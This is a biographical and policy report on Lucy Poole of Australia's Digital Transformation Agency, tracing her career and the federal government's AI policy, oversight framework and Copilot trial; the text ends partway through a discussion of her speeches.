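# Lucy Poole: career in Australian digital government and AI policy

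## Who is Lucy Poole, and what does the Digital Transformation Agency do?

Lucy Poole is a senior Australian public servant and a deputy chief executive officer of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the federal agency that advises on and oversees digital strategy, policy, standards and spending across government. Her division writes the rules that federal agencies follow when they use artificial intelligence (AI). The main one is the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the AI policy), which took effect on 1 September 2024. It is a whole-of-government policy, meaning that it applies across federal agencies.

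Poole is deputy chief executive officer for Digital Strategy, Planning and Performance, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Organisational structure* (2026), in force from 3 August 2026. Her division has four branches. The Strategy and Prioritisation branch and the Digital Capability Planning branch deal with planning. A third handles policy and the Australian Government Architecture, a collection of standards, policies and designs for agencies to reuse. The fourth is the AI Branch, under Ramsey Beydoun. On the chart from a year earlier (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025), Beydoun's branch had the narrower name AI Technical Standards, and Poole's title had already changed from "general manager" to deputy chief executive.

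Two other people share that title. Simon Quarrell runs the investment advice and sourcing division, and Liz Bundy appears on the 2026 chart as a deputy with no named division. Andrew Morrison is the Chief AI Officer and also the DTA's chief technology officer.

Chris Fechner became the agency's chief executive on 13 October 2021 for a five-year term, according to Sadler's *New Digital Transformation Agency CEO appointed*, so his term ended in October 2026. He was still in charge on 31 August 2026, when he signed the Digital Transformation Agency's *DTA Corporate Plan 2026-27* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has since extended his appointment or chosen a successor.

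### From building services to overseeing them

The DTA began as the Digital Transformation Office. According to iTnews' *Paul Shetler quits the DTA*, the office was modelled on the British government's digital service unit, and its first head, Paul Shetler, came from that unit in July 2015. The office's brief was to overhaul every federal digital service that the public deals with directly. It became the Digital Transformation Agency in October 2016. A reshuffle moved Shetler sideways to chief digital officer, and he resigned the following month.

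Until 2021, the DTA both set direction and built digital services. That year the government told it to move from service delivery and project management to advice and strategy, and took away several of its best-known programs: digital identity, the COVIDSafe contact-tracing app and the rebuild of myGov, the online account people use for federal services. Poole had earlier headed the DTA's myGov work. The agency also dropped its design system for government websites and its dashboard of service performance. Sadler puts the budget cut at about A$90 million and says staff numbers were planned to fall from 255 to 227.

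In exchange, the DTA took over the approvals process for investment in information and communications technology (ICT) from the Department of Finance. This process became the basis of much of the agency's present influence. iTnews' *DTA finds its new chief* noted at the time that the change gave the DTA a role across the whole life of an investment. Another report, iTnews' *DTA loses half its leadership team to Defence, Services Australia*, described the resulting agency as one that "has ceased being a builder of tech".

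The DTA has also changed portfolios. In 2021 it moved from Social Services back to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Information Age's *Digital Transformation Agency has new CEO*. It is now in the Finance portfolio, the group of bodies that answer to the finance minister.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) remains small. In its May 2026 budget statement, *Entity resources and planned performance*, the average staffing level falls from 328 in 2025–26 to 273 in 2026–27, a cut of about a sixth. The direct appropriation for running the agency barely changes, at A$54.9 million. The statement also lists A$767 million in total resources, but most of that money sits in or passes through a special account for ICT that the DTA buys on behalf of other agencies.

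### What the DTA can require of other agencies

The Australian Government Directory's *Digital Transformation Agency* describes the DTA as an executive agency and a "non-corporate Commonwealth entity", which means that it is legally part of the Commonwealth, not a separate legal entity. Its functions come from a government order rather than its own act of parliament. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists them: providing strategic and policy leadership, writing and monitoring standards, coordinating and overseeing digital investment, managing common purchasing, advising the minister, and doing whatever else the minister asks. The list includes no power to fine an agency, discipline its staff or cancel its projects.

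The DTA oversees digital and ICT projects through a process it calls the Investment Oversight Framework. Agencies must engage with the DTA before taking a digital or ICT proposal to Cabinet. DTA staff assess whether the plan is sound and meets whole-of-government standards, and ministers receive that advice when they decide what to fund. Once a project has money, the agency running it must agree an assurance plan with the DTA, setting out how it will check that the work is on course. If the project falls behind, escalation rules bring the problem to the attention of ministers and senior officials. In August 2026 the DTA updated the assurance part of the framework to clarify the requirements and reinforce accountability, according to GovTech Review's *DTA updates Assurance Framework for digital investment delivery* (2026).

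According to Pollock's (2026) trade press summary, *DTA*, the agency's third annual report on major digital projects covered 103 projects at 43 agencies, worth more than A$9.7 billion. That is a large sum for an agency of the DTA's size. The 43 agencies remain responsible for delivering the projects. The DTA describes itself as independent of delivery, so its performance measures assess its contribution to results, not the results themselves.

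Ministers can overrule the DTA's advice, and agencies do not always take it. For example, the DTA recommends that significant proposals use a common scheme to classify the digital functions they would provide, so that officials can spot duplication. It aimed for half of significant proposals to do so in 2025–26, and its target for 2026–27 is three-quarters.

Some of the requirements on AI are firm. Under the AI policy, each agency must name an accountable official, who is responsible for carrying out the policy there, and publish an AI transparency statement, which explains in plain language how the agency uses AI. In its annual report, the DTA put compliance in 2024–25 at 100% for the first duty and 98% for the second. These rates are high, but they are weak evidence of how well agencies use AI, because an agency can meet both duties by making an appointment and putting up a web page.

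Much of what the DTA publishes on AI is guidance. In July 2025 it released a technical standard for AI, which it presents as practical help for specialists and business owners. Its AI Reference Architecture, which GovTech Review (2026) listed on 2 November 2026, is a guide to designing AI systems. The AI Review Committee, a cross-service body, advises on the most sensitive or high-risk uses of AI, but agencies are free to reject its advice.

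The DTA's corporate plan for 2026–27 introduces its first overall measure of how well agencies adopt and follow its strategies, policies and standards. The target for the first year is to establish a baseline. The strategic risks listed in the plan include the DTA failing to keep up with AI and its policies and advice losing their relevance.

### Where a deputy chief executive ranks

The Australian Public Service (APS) is the permanent, politically neutral staff of Australia's federal departments and agencies. Its top ranks form the Senior Executive Service (SES), which has three bands, with Band 3 the highest. In a large department, a Band 1 officer typically runs a branch, and a Band 2 officer runs a division of several branches. A Band 3 officer, often titled deputy secretary, oversees several divisions and reports to the secretary, who heads the department.

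Job titles are a poor guide to rank because agencies choose their own. McLaughlin (2025) listed public service appointments from November 2025 in *The Capital Water Cooler*, and put Quarrell's new post as a DTA deputy chief executive under Band 2, along with a first assistant secretary in the health department and a group manager in the Department of Social Services. The Band 3 entry was the chief executive of the Australian Energy Regulator.

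It is fairly safe to infer that Poole was at Band 2. At 30 June 2025 the DTA had two people at that band and nobody at Band 3. It also had two divisions, led by general managers Poole and Wayne Poels, whose published pay for the year differed by about A$1,500. They were probably the two Band 2 officers, and the later change of title to deputy chief executive probably did not change the rank.

So Poole ranks level with a division head in a department, lower than the title "deputy chief executive" might suggest to someone from a company. The DTA's small size partly makes up for this, as there is no Band 3 layer between Poole and the chief executive, and in mid-2025 Poole was one of four members of the agency's executive board.

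### Who else is responsible for AI in government

The DTA writes the AI policy but shares the wider work with several other bodies, most closely the Department of Finance. The two co-lead the Data and Digital Government Strategy, the government's plan for its data and online services up to 2030. AI is one of four priority areas in the strategy's latest implementation plan, according to Pollock (2025), in *Govt releases 2025 Implementation Plan for data and digital strategy*. Finance and the DTA are also two of the three bodies that carry out the APS AI Plan, released in November 2025 to guide AI adoption across the public service.

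The third is the Australian Public Service Commission, the central authority on the APS workforce. It focuses on the people who will use the tools and the skills they need. Its role partly overlaps with the DTA's. The DTA offers its own introductory AI training, and in 2026 it took back the APS Digital Profession, a network of more than 20,000 members that supports digital skills and careers in the service.

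The Department of Industry, Science and Resources deals with AI in the wider economy, including the businesses that develop and sell it, but its work also affects government. It published Australia's AI Ethics Principles in 2019, and the DTA built its AI impact assessment tool, a form for working through the risks of a proposed use, to put those principles into practice inside agencies.

Individual agencies carry the most responsibility for any particular use of AI. Each agency decides whether to adopt a system, assesses the risks and answers for the results. The same applies to the DTA when it uses AI itself. In 2024–25 it made its chief technology officer and chief operating officer responsible for carrying out the AI policy internally, and it required staff to complete internal training before using generative AI tools. Neither officer belonged to Poole's division, whose AI work is for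 the rest of the government.

### What the evidence on Poole consists of

Most public information about Poole comes from her or from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA's staff biography, *Lucy Poole*, describes her division's work and briefly lists her earlier employers: the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Australian Public Service Commission, state government, private companies and the British civil service. IPAA ACT's *Lucy Poole*, from a professional body for public administrators, and ADAPT's *Lucy Poole*, from a company that runs events for technology executives, repeat whole sentences from that biography, so they add little independent confirmation. ICEGOV's *Lucy Poole*, an older profile for an international conference, is more useful because it includes a job missing from the current DTA biography, head of myGov and government digital experience.

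The staff biography refers to "emerging technologies" but does not mention AI by name, and it still uses the division's former title. The organisation charts are firmer evidence that AI falls within Poole's job. The charts and the annual reports are dependable on posts and reporting lines, and they are published often enough to show roughly when a title or a branch changed.

The DTA publishes the texts of Poole's speeches, which are a source for Poole's views. They include the keynote that Poole (2026) gave to the Data and Digital Governance Summit on 22 April. That text carries the standard warning to check it against delivery, since a speaker may depart from the script. Speeches by serving officials also set out the government's position, and readers can seldom tell which opinions are personal.

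There are few interviews with Poole, and the trade press often relies on the agency's own material. For example, FST Media's *Shaping the future of digital government*, which features Poole, describes the DTA's role in much the same words as the biography. Independent reporters have covered the agency's restructures more than Poole, whom they usually mention in a line or two. When two senior colleagues left soon after the 2021 overhaul, iTnews noted that Poole was the only general manager remaining.

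## What did Poole do before taking charge of digital strategy?

Poole came to digital government from recruitment and public service reform. The biographies mention no technical job before the DTA. According to HerCanberra's *Future Generation*, a magazine profile from mid-2017, Poole held a post in the British civil service and worked for a large private recruitment firm in London before settling in Canberra. The profile does not date either job or name the department or firm. Poole told the magazine that she spent a year as a recruitment consultant, and that the job taught her that companies face the same "people challenges" as government.

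Neither the Digital Transformation Agency's staff biography nor the older conference profile of Poole at the agency gives the state, role or years of Poole's state government work, and the magazine profile doesn't mention it.

### Reform projects at the Australian Public Service Commission

Poole's first federal post with a known title was group manager of APS Reform at the Australian Public Service Commission. If she led the commission's staff app from the start of its trial, as the profile implies, she was there by August 2016. She had left by the time the profile appeared.

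The commission had 207 staff in June 2017, for a public service of about 152,000, according to the annual report of the Australian Public Service Commission (2017). In that report, the commissioner, John Lloyd, predicted that digital delivery and AI would disrupt public service work, and argued that the service needed flexible working arrangements to cope. The commission treated AI as a workforce issue, and Poole held the title of "Future of Work Champion" alongside the reform job.

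HerCanberra credits Poole with leading three "firsts" at the commission: a policy hackathon with 500 graduates, a crowdsourced recruitment brand called "Brandit" and a staff app called Ripple.

At the commission's hackathon, called GradHack, new graduate recruits worked in small teams with people they did not know. They had three hours to devise a solution to a real public service problem and pitch it to executives. The commission held its second GradHack in 2017. It is unclear which GradHack drew the 500 graduates mentioned in the profile.

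The public service kept using the hackathon format. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG 2022) ran a two-day policy hackathon for the commission, with 400 graduates in random groups of seven or eight. Two years later, 700 took part in another, according to APS Reform's *Grads hack megatrends* (2024). This is good evidence that the public service found the events worth repeating, but not that they changed policy. The commission's 2017 report counted GradHack among its events for engaging staff and building networks.

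The branding project was a competition the commission called "Brand It". APS staff could propose a tagline of up to 200 characters to promote the service as an employer. SBS News' *Bureaucrats to get their own brand* reported that the judges included Lloyd and Martin Parkinson, the head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and would reveal the winner on 1 March, almost certainly in 2017. The organisers, mindful of the British internet vote that produced the ship's name "Boaty McBoatface", warned entrants that jokes would earn no extra points.

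The commission planned to use the winning entry on its APSjobs website and in other media. Under a privacy notice for entrants, the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS ‘Brand It’ Competition* (2021), it could also pass parts of any entry, including a losing one, to the entrant's agency without the entrant's name, to help the agency understand its own culture. It is unclear which tagline won or how long the service used it.

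Ripple, a smartphone app intended to get public servants talking about performance at work, is much better documented. Users received one question a day, such as whether their manager had given them feedback in the past fortnight, and could then see how others across the service had answered. The commission wrote the questions and hired a Brisbane firm, Liquid Interactive, to develop the app. The Canberra Times' *Smartphone app to target underperforming public service workers* described the project less positively, as the latest attempt in a long struggle to deal with poor performers, whom the commission preferred to call "lower value employees".

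The trial ran from August to December 2016. The commission randomly selected 2,000 staff from 30 agencies, all at Executive Level 1, a middle-management grade below the SES. More than 1,000 of them answered a question every day, and 1,400 answered at least three-quarters of the questions, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Innovative, collaborative and high performance government*. The developer's figures in Good Design Awards' *Ripple App* (2018) differ slightly, with 1,500 participants at 31 agencies and more than 1,100 answering nearly every day.

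It is less certain whether Ripple improved anyone's work. The commission reported gains on 13 indicators, including motivation and people's awareness of their own strengths and weaknesses. The developer reported that 51% of engaged participants said the app helped them make adjustments at work. These results appear to be self-reported, and neither account mentions a comparison group. The commission called the trial a success in its October 2017 annual report, before finishing the evaluation originally due that June.

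The Canberra Times had reported a plan to extend Ripple to the whole workforce in 2017, but that October the commission was still working out the next steps. It is unclear whether the wider rollout happened. The app won a gold Good Design Award in 2018. HerCanberra called it the first "APS-wide" app of its kind, which fits the range of agencies but overstates the number of users, since 2,000 people were little more than 1% of the service.

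In the profile, Poole argued that the APS could be as innovative and flexible as private companies if it became more comfortable with experiments, "failing fast and pivoting" and controlled risks. She said the tension between working that way and keeping the public's trust kept her in the service, and she returned to this theme in her later speeches on AI.

### A short stay at Prime Minister and Cabinet

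When the profile appeared, Poole had "recently moved" to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet through what HerCanberra called the APS Talent Council program. Talent councils were groups of senior officials who picked promising executives from across the service and helped them into jobs that would broaden their experience. The commission, Poole's employer until then, supported the councils.

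The scheme was new. In 2016–17 the heads of departments formed a Secretaries Talent Council, which intensively assessed ten deputy secretaries and planned their development. The commission reported similar exercises for other SES and executive ranks, and Poole presumably took part in one. Her selection suggests that senior colleagues rated her highly, though the published accounts do not give reasons for individual choices.

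Her job at the department is unknown. The DTA's biography mentions only "senior executive roles" there and at the commission. She was at the department only briefly. In December 2021, iTnews reported that Poole had worked at the DTA for more than four years, so she must have joined by the end of 2017, probably in the second half of that year.

### Digital skills at the DTA

Poole's first known job at the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) was head of digital capability, which meant improving the digital skills of public servants. This work was already under way. On 28 July 2017 the agency announced a set of skills programs in *Building digital capability to drive transformation* (2017). They included 200 places for apprentices and cadets, the largest intake in the ten years of those schemes. The agency had also begun exploratory work with the commission on digital training, including for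 senior executives. Poole had just come from the commission, which made her an obvious choice to run a joint program with it.

In mid-2018 Poole published a post on the DTA's blog about what helped and hindered digital change in government. Apolitical, a website for public servants, republished it. The post drew on in-depth interviews with people across federal organisations. *What makes digitisation so tough* does not give the number of interviews or name the agencies, so it is best read as a list of common complaints that doesn't show how common each one was.

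Several complaints were about how government is organised. Staffing caps limit how many people an agency may employ, so an agency that needs a developer may have to use a contractor even if it would rather hire. Poole wrote that contractors could be "a huge help", but agencies struggled to pass contractors' skills on to permanent staff. Interviewees also described hierarchies that discouraged diverse thinking and group problem-solving, fear of failure, and processes that pushed teams to arrive with a finished solution. Procurement rules and old laws, policies and technology slowed things further.

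Data specialists, developers and designers were hard to attract from better-paid jobs in bigger cities. They were also hard to keep, because managers often did not understand their skills and they had little room for promotion. Many interviewees were tired of management jargon. Some took "digital" to mean technology, while others took it to mean a process or a mindset. Poole thought most people who heard the word concluded it had nothing to do with them.

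The interviews also showed that it helped to get to know colleagues, think about a service's users, and hear about successful work elsewhere in government.

The post was unusually frank for an official blog. iTnews' *DTA calls out contractors and consultants as barriers to change* presented it as a sign of mounting impatience at the agency, which was getting a new chief executive, Randall Brugeaud, after Gavin Slater left that June. The headline was harsher than the post. Poole complained about the caps that made agencies depend on contractors, and her remark about consultants concerned their vocabulary.

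Poole's answer to these problems was training. She wrote that 92% of public service organisations wanted to improve their digital capability within three years, but fewer than 20% had formal training to help them do it. The DTA and the commission had tested a leadership course on senior executives from 20 organisations and drafted 11 learning standards, which set out the skills digital jobs require and how to teach them. Nearly 100 women in senior technology posts were receiving mentoring or coaching. The entry-level schemes had placed more than 280 graduates, apprentices and cadets over two years.

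These programs could help with skills and perhaps a little with culture, but none of them changed the staffing caps or the procurement rules. Peter Woolcott, who followed Lloyd as commissioner, later said in *Opening Address at the DTA Digital Summit* that the joint program had trained almost 10% of the federal senior executive and produced 17 learning standards. Those figures show that the program grew after Poole's post, but they don't measure whether services improved.

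### myGov and life events

Some time between mid-2018 and late 2019, Poole moved from work on skills to work on services, as head of myGov and government digital experience. GovInsider interviewed her in 2019 for a series on women in government technology, and the job title in the headline, *Lucy Poole, Head of Government Digital Experience, Digital Transformation Agency, Australia*, omits myGov. A colleague, Jonathon Thorpe, also oversaw the myGov rebuild for a time before the Digital Transformation Agency lost the project in 2021. It is unclear how the two divided the work or when responsibility passed between them.

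The interview was mostly about life events, an approach that designs services around moments such as a birth or the loss of a job rather than around agency boundaries. Poole argued that agencies tend to improve their own services without looking at the whole. A person may be satisfied with each contact and still think poorly of government, because the overall experience shapes their opinion. Poole called a focus on the customer the "secret sauce" for getting agencies and governments to work together. She added that technology was only part of the solution and that vulnerable people would still need other ways to get help.

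New parents in Australia have to register the birth with their state or territory, then enrol the baby in Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme, and claim any family payments through Centrelink, the federal welfare service. They give much the same information each time. A pilot led by the Australian Capital Territory aimed to automate all three steps by reusing information that governments already held. In December 2019, the Australian Data and Digital Council, a forum of federal, state and territory ministers, planned to test it in the territory and parts of Queensland before a national rollout. Ministers also hoped that an easier process would lead more parents to register births.

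The birth project was one of several. The Australian Digital Council's *5 April 2019* (2019) communiqué, issued under the forum's earlier name, listed two others, one to make it simpler to tell governments about a death and one for people looking for work. By September the DTA was also working on retirement, according to iTnews' *Govts band together to create national disability dataset*.

On 6 September 2019, in Brisbane, the ministers agreed on national principles for such projects. The principles called for less duplication, efficient use of shared resources and more learning between governments (Australian Data and Digital Council, 2019). Every state and territory except Western Australia appears on the attendance list. The agreement was modest, as the communiqué sets no deadline for carrying out the principles and gives no funding figure for life events, although the federal government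 offered up to A$15 million at the same meeting for a pilot dataset on disability.

Poole named the endorsement as her biggest achievement of 2019. She thought it showed that governments now accepted life events as a legitimate way to join up services, and that the time spent "building capability, advocating and networking" had been worthwhile. She credited her colleagues in what she called the govX team. Some of the interview was official language, as one sentence on the value of life events is almost identical to one in the ministers' December communiqué.

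In September 2020 ministers agreed on an updated set of principles to replace the 2019 text, and listed natural disasters among the events that services should cover, according to the Australian Data and Digital Council (2020). By then the council's own future was in doubt, because the system of intergovernmental councils it belonged to had ended that May and the council was under review.

Poole moved to digital strategy between late 2019 and December 2021, by which time she was general manager for digital strategy, standards and policy.

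## How did the digital strategy post come to include AI policy?

Poole took on AI policy as an extension of her work on digital strategy. Her division took shape after the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) lost half its leadership team in December 2021, including Jonathon Thorpe, the general manager for discovery and sourcing. In January 2022 the agency advertised for new executives, including branch managers for strategy, investment priorities and "discovery", which meant developing new digital projects at an early stage, according to iTnews' *DTA tries to rebuild its team after leadership losses*. All three areas ended up under Poole. By 2 September 2022 she was general manager for Digital Strategy, Architecture and Discovery, according to a DTA organisation chart of that date. It is unclear when in those months she took the title.

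None of her division's five branches then had AI in its name, but Brendan Reilly's branch covered "Architecture and Emerging Technology", and the agency treated AI as an emerging technology. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), Chris Fechner described work with agencies on guidance for using AI, such as virtual assistants. So Poole's division was probably doing some AI work before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

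### The work that came first

The DTA launched the first version of the Australian Government Architecture in December 2021. In OpenGov Asia's interview *Increasing the Pace of the Australian Public Service’s Digital Transformation*, Poole described it as a way to save agencies time and stop them paying twice for the same thing. She acknowledged that reusing existing designs has limits, because two services may share a platform's core functions but have different requirements. She also pointed out that agencies have to shut down old systems, which takes years of commitment and rarely makes a good-news story.

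The division also managed the digital investment pipeline, the government's overview of projects that agencies expect to seek money for. DTA staff used it to set priorities for each budget and to plan up to ten years ahead. Wayne Poels's division handled the later stages. It tested proposals before ministers decided on them and then checked delivery.

The third part of the job was the strategy itself. The DTA helped the previous government produce a Digital Government Strategy in late 2021, and Poole's division later led the agency's work on the Data and Digital Government Strategy. The Australian Government now presents the AI policy on that strategy's website as the foundation for AI transformation in the public service.

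AI policy probably went to Poole rather than to the chief technology officer, Andrew Morrison, because her division already wrote rules for the whole of government and knew what agencies were planning to build. The clearest evidence of the new duty is Poole's biography at IPAA ACT, which lists among her tasks the agency's policies, governance models and assurance frameworks for generative AI across the APS.

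### A new title in 2025

By August 2024 the division had become Strategy, Planning and Performance, with Poole still its general manager. Poole and Poels were both general managers on the Digital Transformation Agency's chart of 12 March 2025 and deputy chief executives on its chart of 21 August. The change may have come that month, as a notice from RIMPA (2025), a records management association, still called Poole a general manager on 6 August.

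This was almost certainly a new title, not a promotion. Both division heads received it, and Poole kept the same four branches. The Digital Transformation Agency's old and current staff pages for Poole describe her duties in nearly the same words. In December 2025 the agency used both titles for her at once.

The rank of the other division head's job supports the same conclusion. The job was Band 2 when Poels won it in 2022, according to iTnews' *DTA appoints new CTO, investment exec in leadership reset*, and it stayed at Band 2 when Simon Quarrell took it over under the new title. iTnews had reported the job as Band 3 when the DTA first advertised it, but the later report is the better guide because it covers the actual appointment.

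Between 21 August and 3 September 2025, the Digital Transformation Agency separately renamed its "AI Technical Standards" branch the "AI Branch". Ramsey Beydoun ran it under both names. The agency did not give a reason on the charts, but the broader name suits a branch whose work had spread well beyond technical standards.

### The taskforce and the Copilot trial

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) did much of its early work on generative AI through the AI in Government Taskforce, which it led jointly with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The taskforce borrowed staff from across the public service and finished on 30 June 2024. *Responsible choices*, the DTA's announcement of the AI policy, says the taskforce's work contributed directly to the policy. In the announcement, Poole said the taskforce had shown the need for "a centralised approach". It is unclear whether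 she led the DTA's part of the taskforce.

The taskforce also supported a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The prime minister announced the trial on 16 November 2023. The DTA coordinated the trial, which ran from 1 January to 30 June 2024. *Artificial intelligence in the public sector*, a chapter of a Parliament of Australia inquiry report, summarises the evaluation.

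Of the participants who answered the survey, 69% agreed that Copilot helped them finish tasks faster and 61% that it improved the quality of their work. Two in five said they could spend more time on higher-level work, such as strategy or dealing with staff. But only one in three participants used Copilot daily. Training seemed to make people a good deal more confident in using the tool. Of those who had three or more kinds of training, 75% were confident, 28 percentage points more than those who had one kind.

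These figures are weak evidence of a productivity gain because they record what users thought, not how much work they did. The DTA described the main finding as a "perceived improvement" in summarising, drafting and searching for information.

The evaluators also found that Copilot could make existing weaknesses in data security and record-keeping worse. Staff were unsure when to disclose that they had used it, and whether freedom of information law covered AI transcripts of meetings. Some worried about their jobs or about depending on one supplier. The report made eight recommendations, including specialised training, clearer guidance and monitoring of the effects on the workforce. It did not endorse Copilot, and agencies that wanted to buy it had to assess for themselves whether it met their needs and was worth the money.

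### The first AI policy

Ministers launched the AI policy on 15 August 2024. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* named them as Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, and Ed Husic, then the industry minister. Gallagher made the political case that AI could raise productivity and improve services, while Poole explained what agencies would have to do.

The policy took effect on 1 September. Agencies had 90 days, until the end of November, to name their accountable officials to the DTA. Poole wanted these officials to be the main point of contact on AI, inside their agency and with other agencies. They were to connect the right teams, collect information and take part in cross-government work.

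Agencies then had until the end of February 2025, six months from the start, to publish their AI transparency statements. Each statement had to explain why the agency used AI or was considering it, how it monitored the systems, and how it protected the public from harm. It also had to identify uses in which people might deal with AI without a human in between. Poole insisted that the statements be written in plain language.

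The DTA met its deadlines, naming its officials on 1 November 2024 and publishing a full statement on 4 December. By May 2026 Beydoun had replaced Morrison as one of the two officials, according to the DTA's AI transparency statement, so one of them now works in Poole's division. The statement still listed two of the duties under "the CTO", apparently because nobody had updated that passage. This small slip shows that an agency can comply with the policy and still leave readers unsure who is responsible for what.

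The policy did not apply to the defence portfolio or the national intelligence community. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the Commonwealth, could choose whether to follow it.

### What the parliamentary inquiry heard

The Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2025), chaired by Linda Burney, examined how public bodies were using AI soon after the policy began. Of the 40 agencies that answered its questions, 24 were using generative AI and seven had blocked or restricted public AI tools. But only 12% of APS workers surveyed by the Community and Public Sector Union between August and October 2024 said they used AI to help with their work. The union's figure may not represent the whole service, but it suggests that an agency could count as an AI user even if few of its staff used AI.

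The union told the inquiry that nobody had a clear picture of how far AI had spread across the service. Farida Akhtar, another contributor, also complained about missing data and argued that more openness could increase public trust. The first policy left this gap because transparency statements describe each agency's general approach, so even dozens of them do not provide a list of systems.

Other witnesses were more worried about decisions that affect individuals. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, warned that an AI system trained on a wrong reading of the law could produce a very large number of wrong decisions that officials would then have to reverse. The Australian Human Rights Commission said that agencies could not fix bias once and then forget about it. Although Robodebt did not use AI, several contributors cited the unlawful automated scheme,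 which raised debts against welfare recipients, as a warning about automation without enough human judgement.

The inquiry's account of the Copilot trial draws on the DTA's submission and written answers, which it attributes to the agency rather than to Poole. It is unclear whether she gave evidence in person to the inquiry or at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question officials about spending.

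### The technical standard

The DTA's July 2025 technical standard for AI covers the whole life of a system. Poole said the aim was to make Australia a leader in safe adoption "without stifling innovation". According to Dundas Lawyers, the standard applies to products with at least one AI model, to AI embedded in other services and to public tools such as ChatGPT. It does not cover automated decision-making, although agencies may adapt it for that purpose.

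That exclusion leaves out many systems like Robodebt. The standard is also voluntary. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations*, part of the current AI policy, "strongly" recommends it.

### The APS AI Plan and its money

Gallagher announced the APS AI Plan on 12 November 2025. It has 15 initiatives, which officials from five departments and agencies developed together. The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for budget hearings in May 2026, gives the funding as A$225.2 million over four years, divided as follows:

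| Recipient | Amount (A$ million) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and the DTA | 166.4 | Expanding the GovAI platform and piloting GovAI Chat, an AI assistant for public servants |
| Finance | 28.9 | A central team to speed up adoption |
| Australian Public Service Commission and the DTA | 22.1 | Training and workforce planning |
| DTA | 7.7 | AI governance and the AI Review Committee |

The DTA's share, which pays for the work closest to Poole's job, is about 3% of the total. Nearly three-quarters goes to building and running tools. Most of the plan's money is therefore outside Poole's area, but this does not prove that the government undervalues governance, because rules cost less than software.

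The DTA leads or co-leads six of the 15 initiatives. By May 2026 it had finished four of them, including the revised AI policy, guidance on buying AI and a new cloud policy. A new division in Finance is responsible for delivering the whole plan.

The plan also created a second AI role in each agency, the chief AI officer, who promotes adoption while the accountable official oversees governance. By 22 May 2026, less than six weeks before the deadline, only 37 of the 104 agencies required to appoint a chief AI officer had told Finance they had done so.

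### What the revised policy added

The revised AI policy took effect on 15 December 2025. Poole presented it as building on the first version, and the earlier duties and exemptions remain. The main difference is that the new rules cover individual uses of AI, while the first policy dealt mostly with each agency as a whole.

By the first new deadline, 15 June 2026, each agency had to have a strategic position on AI adoption and explain it to staff. The position had to set out how the agency would find and take up opportunities. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, it can be a separate AI strategy or an addition to an existing one.

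Most of the other duties fall due on 15 December 2026. Agencies must train all staff in responsible AI use, give staff and the public a way to report safety concerns, and have a clear process for handling incidents. They must also keep an internal register of the AI uses that the policy covers, with a named owner for each, and share it with the DTA every six months. The register partly addresses the union's complaint to the inquiry, because the DTA will at last have a list of systems across most of the government. However, the policy does not require agencies to publish their registers.

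The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* sets out how agencies must check a new use of AI:

1. During design, staff compare the proposed use with the policy's criteria and record whether it is in scope.
2. If it is, they begin an impact assessment, with the DTA's tool or an equivalent process of their own. They rate the "inherent" risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards.
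3. If that rating is high, they report the use to the accountable official, and a board or senior executive must oversee it.
4. They finish the assessment and put the agreed safeguards in place before the system goes live.
5. Afterwards they monitor the system and update the assessment if its use changes materially. An agency that decides to deploy a high-risk use must also tell the DTA and review it at least once a year.

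Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to apply the rules to AI they already use. Until then, a system that predates the policy may be running without an impact assessment, even if a similar new system would need one.

The process depends heavily on agencies assessing their own systems honestly and competently, because the agency that wants a system also decides whether the policy covers it and how risky it is. Poole defended the general approach when the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the revision, saying it gave agencies "the space to explore and experiment responsibly".

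### The AI Review Committee

The AI Review Committee is a check from outside the agency, though its advice is not binding. Early in 2026 the DTA was recruiting eight people for its AI work, including someone to set up and manage the committee. Poole, then acting chief executive, confirmed the plans to iTnews (*DTA seeks federal AI oversight committee lead*).

The committee advises on new uses of AI with high "residual" risk, which is the risk that remains after the agency has added safeguards. Agencies can also bring it proposals they consider especially sensitive, complex or novel. It can look at a serious incident once the agency has finished its own response. Poole said in the 22 June announcement by the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) that the committee was not meant to replace the agencies' own accountability.

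The finance minister appoints the committee's members, and Fechner is the chair. The other five come from the AI Safety Institute in the industry department, the privacy regulator, the National Office of Cyber Security, the Australian Public Service Commission and the tax office. Poole is not a member, although the DTA administers the committee. No member comes from a university, a union or a community group, so the people most likely to object to a government use of AI are not represented.

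The committee had held its first meeting by 17 July 2026, when Poole (2026) mentioned it in a speech to the chairs of agencies' audit committees.

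## What has Poole said about AI in government?

Poole's statements on AI are mostly about how agencies should use it rather than whether they should. An early example is her interview with OpenGov Asia, which probably dates from late 2022 because an independent audit of myGov was under way at the time. The interview treats AI as a prospect for the next five to ten years. Poole thought public trust would grow if agencies used AI responsibly and kept people's data safe, but said more work was needed to combine "human values like transparency and fairness" with efficiency. The article does not always separate her views from the writer's, so it is unclear which of them suggested that quantum computing could keep AI improving when training data runs short.

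The DTA has since published four speeches, from August 2025 to August 2026, in which Poole discusses AI at length. According to its news page, she gave another keynote later in 2026, at Government Innovation Week.

### Do safeguards let agencies move faster?

At the Tech in Gov conference on 12 August 2025, Poole (2025) argued that standards and assurance tools give staff the confidence to experiment and leaders the confidence to invest. She compared them to a car's brakes, citing Liming Zhu of Data61, the data science arm of Australia's national science agency. Zhu had told a panel that brakes help us go faster, since a driver who trusts them can risk a higher speed. Poole also warned that a single misstep could stall progress and damage public trust in the government, which would take a long time to rebuild.

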